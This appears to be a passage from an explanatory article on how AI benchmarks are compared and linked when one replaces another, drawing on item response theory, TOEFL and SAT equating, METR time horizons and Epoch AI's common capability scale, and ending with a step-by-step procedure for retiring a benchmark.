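Using a separate ability for each benchmark helped slightly more for two reasoning benchmarks than for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, the opposite of what their labels would predict. The gain averaged 0.012 for two benchmarks with the same capability label, and was nearly three times that for two with the same safety label.

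These findings don't depend on old, weak models. Eight of the nine main results held both for the 27 models from before October 2024 and for the 26 later ones. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models, at 0.38 compared with 0.21.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Scores on two capability benchmarks can correlate strongly because the models differ so widely in general ability, as the test-takers did on the TOEFL speaking tasks. For example, a model with 685 billion parameters will beat one with 0.5 billion at almost everything.

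For a simple example, suppose that each benchmark score is the sum of a model's general ability and a skill specific to that benchmark. The two specific skills are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The correlation between the benchmarks is then

variance of general ability / (variance of general ability + 1)

In a mixed group of old, new, large and small models, general ability might have a variance of 9, so the correlation would be 0.90. The leading models are much closer in ability, so among them the variance might be 0.25 and the correlation only 0.20. The two benchmarks would then rank the whole group similarly but the leading models almost independently, so the 0.90 would badly mislead someone choosing between the leading models.

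Builders can reduce this problem by checking whether the new benchmark correlates more strongly with the old one than with unrelated benchmarks, using the same models. They can also remove the influence of general ability before calculating correlations, as Desai and colleagues suggest for future work. Restricting the comparison to the leading models is harder because there are so few of them. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with true values from about zero to 0.9.

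Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower on a new benchmark than on the old one, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, but a score of 70% would mean something different on each. To compare scores across the two benchmarks, researchers need to link their scales.

### Linking two benchmarks

The one-parameter formula makes linking simple if the new questions differ from the old ones only in difficulty. It implies that the logit of a score, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, equals ability minus difficulty:

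ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

Harder questions then lower every model's logit by the same amount, but the percentages by different amounts. In this example, two models have taken both benchmarks and a third has taken only the old one.

| Model | Old score | New score | Old logit | New logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 2.20 | 0.00 | −2.20 |
| B | 75% | 25% | 1.10 | −1.10 | −2.20 |
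| C | 95% | 68% (predicted) | 2.94 | 0.75 | −2.20 |

A loses 40 points and B loses 50, but the logit falls by 2.2 for both. Subtracting 2.2 from C's logit gives the prediction of 68%. Equivalently, the odds of success on the new benchmark are lower by a factor of 9 for both A and B, with A's falling from 9:1 to 1:1. C's odds should therefore fall from 19:1 to about 2.1:1, which is 68%.

If C scores 40% instead, its two scores don't fit the link. A score of 40% on the new benchmark corresponds to about 86% on the old one, but C scored 95%. With 500 questions on each benchmark, luck in the choice of questions would usually leave C between about 56% and 78% on the new one, so it is unlikely to explain a score of 40%. C may have memorised some of the old questions, or the new benchmark may require a skill that A and B have and C lacks. The link can't show which, but the mismatch is a reason for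 the builders to investigate before they publish C's score as a measure of the same ability.

This calculation assumes that all the questions in each benchmark are equally hard. If half of the new questions were trivial and the other half impossible, A and C would both score about 50%, and C's score would not be a warning. The calculation also assumes that one ability explains all the scores, that both benchmarks separate strong and weak models equally sharply, that no model gets answers right by guessing, and that the answer keys contain no mistakes. On a multiple-choice test with four options, B's 25% would be no better than chance, so it could not help determine the link. The models must also take both benchmarks under the same conditions, including the same software and time limits.

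Researchers can relax some of these assumptions by fitting a formula with a slope:

new logit = a + slope × old logit

A slope of 1 means the new benchmark only shifts the scores, while any other slope means it also stretches or compresses the differences between models.

### Two real links

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a line relating logit scores on MMLU to those on its successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models tested on both. The slope was 0.98, which is consistent with a constant shift in scores, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.16. The result also depends on the scale, since the slope was 1.31 when raw percentages were used instead of logits. Costa points out that MMLU-Pro is not just a new edition of the same test, so a slope near 1 doesn't prove that the two benchmarks measure the same ability. Differences in the models'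 general ability could also produce such a slope.

Costa also links two versions of a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Across seven models that METR had measured with both versions, the slope of new against old on a logarithmic scale was 1.21, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it would be about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. The revision seems to have stretched the scale, even though the organisation and the measurement's name stayed the same.

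Six or seven models are too few to link old and new scores precisely. Costa calculates that these comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differed from 1 only if the difference was about 25% or more. To detect a difference of 10%, researchers would need 23 to 31 models in common, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. They would need fewer if they chose models from across the whole range of old scores.

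Papageorgiou and colleagues linked the 2026 TOEFL reading and listening sections to the old scale using 5,744 test-takers and twelve overlapping sets of questions. The sets included anchor items whose difficulty on the old scale ETS already knew, and these gave a linking slope of 1.03 for reading and 0.95 for listening. For writing and speaking, the researchers used groups of about 500 and 700 people to match scores on the 2026 test to scores on an earlier set of forms.

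AI researchers have an advantage over exam boards in comparing old and new tests, because people learn from taking a test and change over the years. A developer who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can run the new benchmark on it five years later, and neither the passage of time nor the old benchmark will have changed it. Closed models are less useful for this because companies withdraw them.

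A link should also hold for different groups of candidates, such as men and women. Liu and Dorans (2013) distinguish between deliberate changes to a test's specifications and small, unavoidable departures from them. After a deliberate change, they recommend checking whether scores are still equivalent with score equity assessment, which tests whether the link is the same across groups. Benchmark builders could do the same with models grouped by developer. If a link fitted to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models predicts scores that are 15 points too high for Chinese models, no single conversion table will be fair to both groups.

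### Epoch AI's common scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended linking from two benchmarks to 38. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work, had 1,324 scores from 179 models. That is only about 19% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Two models can still be compared if a chain of shared benchmarks connects them, in the same way that chess players who have never met can be compared through their common opponents. The formula is

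score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which controls how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the formula, so Epoch has to fix two points on the scale, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can still differ in slope, which is how sharply the expected score rises with capability. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13, so ARC-AGI separates models near its own level well but barely separates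 others.

Ho and colleagues found that the scale's estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. This agreement gives the scale some outside support, though both measures probably reflect the same general ability.

The scale's main limitation is that it describes each model with a single number. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. People would be even harder to place on such a scale, because whether they rank above or below models depends on the test. Most people solve ARC-AGI's grid puzzles easily but do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models have done well on the science questions and badly on the puzzles.

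Ho and colleagues also used average scores instead of answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark in half would make it count twice, even with the same questions. The newest benchmarks tend to look harder than they are, because few models have scored well enough on them to establish their difficulty. The method also needs models tested on several benchmarks, and scores from outside sources often come from different test setups.

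The method can place two benchmarks on the same scale even if they measure different things. To check whether a new benchmark continues an old one, a builder can compare models' actual scores with the predicted ones. If the models that score above or below prediction on one version consistently do the same on the other, the two versions probably share a specific skill as well as general ability. If the errors are unrelated, the common scale is no reason to treat the new benchmark as a continuation of the old one.

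### A procedure for replacing a benchmark

Builders could use these methods in the following order.

1. **Write down the claim.** State what both versions should measure, what the new one leaves out or adds, and what results would show that they differ. Choose these limits before seeing any scores.

2. **Run both versions on the same models and people while the old one still separates them.** Use the same software and time limits. Waiting until the old benchmark is saturated makes the link much less precise. On 500 questions, the standard error of a logit is about three and a half times as large at a score of 98% as at 50%. For this reason, Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. People should take both versions too, because a link that holds for models may fail for them.

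3. **Keep anchor items.** SuperGLUE retained two of GLUE's tasks, but a better plan is to set aside unpublished questions when the first version comes out, because published ones are more likely to be contaminated.

4. **Publish item-level data.** *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends releasing the questions and the test conditions as well as the models' responses. The paper's own collection includes 444 models, but some of its datasets have answers from as few as 11, so even this much openness may not be enough for a precise link. Builders who need to keep their questions secret can at least publish a table of right and wrong answers with numbered questions.

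5. **Name the filter models.** Readers can then allow for the handicap that filtering imposes on those models and perhaps on their successors.

6. **Give the successor a new name if the link fails.** A builder might require a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, a corrected correlation above 0.9, and a clearly lower correlation with unrelated benchmarks. A benchmark that misses these limits can still be worth using, but its scores should not continue the old graph.

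7. **Set a retirement rule.** For example, the builders could stop using a benchmark to rank leading models when the best scores less than 5% of the scale above the median, the limit that Desai and colleagues used for saturation. They could go on using it for smaller models that it still separates.

The more a redesign changes, the more evidence the second and third steps must produce. Center for Assessment's *Re-Envisioning Performance Standards Validation* makes this point about American state exams. Shortening a test in proportion may require little extra evidence, but dropping a performance task or moving from paper to computer can require a lot to show that the old pass marks still apply.

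### What exam boards and benchmark builders already do

According to *Tests in Transition*, the College Board decided before it revised the SAT in 2005 that scores on the new critical reading section had to be equatable with those on the old verbal section, and likewise in mathematics. That decision constrained much of the design work. ETS then compared the specifications, questions, reliability and size of the errors in the old and new sections, and studied how their scores were related.

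Exam boards also routinely analyse answers to individual questions, though they generally keep them private. They don't always manage to link old and new versions directly, as the new TOEFL writing and speaking sections show. They don't select questions based on whether a machine fails them, so they have no filter models to name.

Benchmark builders take these steps much less often. The table compares TOEFL with the 445 articles in the review by Bean and colleagues.

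| Step | TOEFL | Benchmark articles |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Yes | 78.2% |
| Compare it with similar tests | Yes | 35.2% |
| Measure people's performance | Yes | 32.4% |
| Estimate uncertainty or test differences statistically | Yes | 16.0% |
| Keep anchor items | Reading and listening | Not counted |

Even the 35.2% figure is too high as a measure of proper linking on shared models, because it covers any comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities. In 61.2% of the articles, the ability combined several smaller ones, so a successor benchmark could keep the name and change the mixture, for instance by including more planning and less arithmetic in a test of reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately, which would make such a change visible. They also recommend that anyone who adapts an earlier benchmark report scores on both versions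 and explain each modification.

These checks can be expensive. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, and paying people to take two versions of an expert-level benchmark would cost far more. But the team has published its models' answers and scores, so the builder of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same 53 models and compare the results with the published ones. Even a university group should be able to afford this. The data will stay useful only if someone keeps adding new models, because a link based on models from 2025 may not hold for those from 2027.
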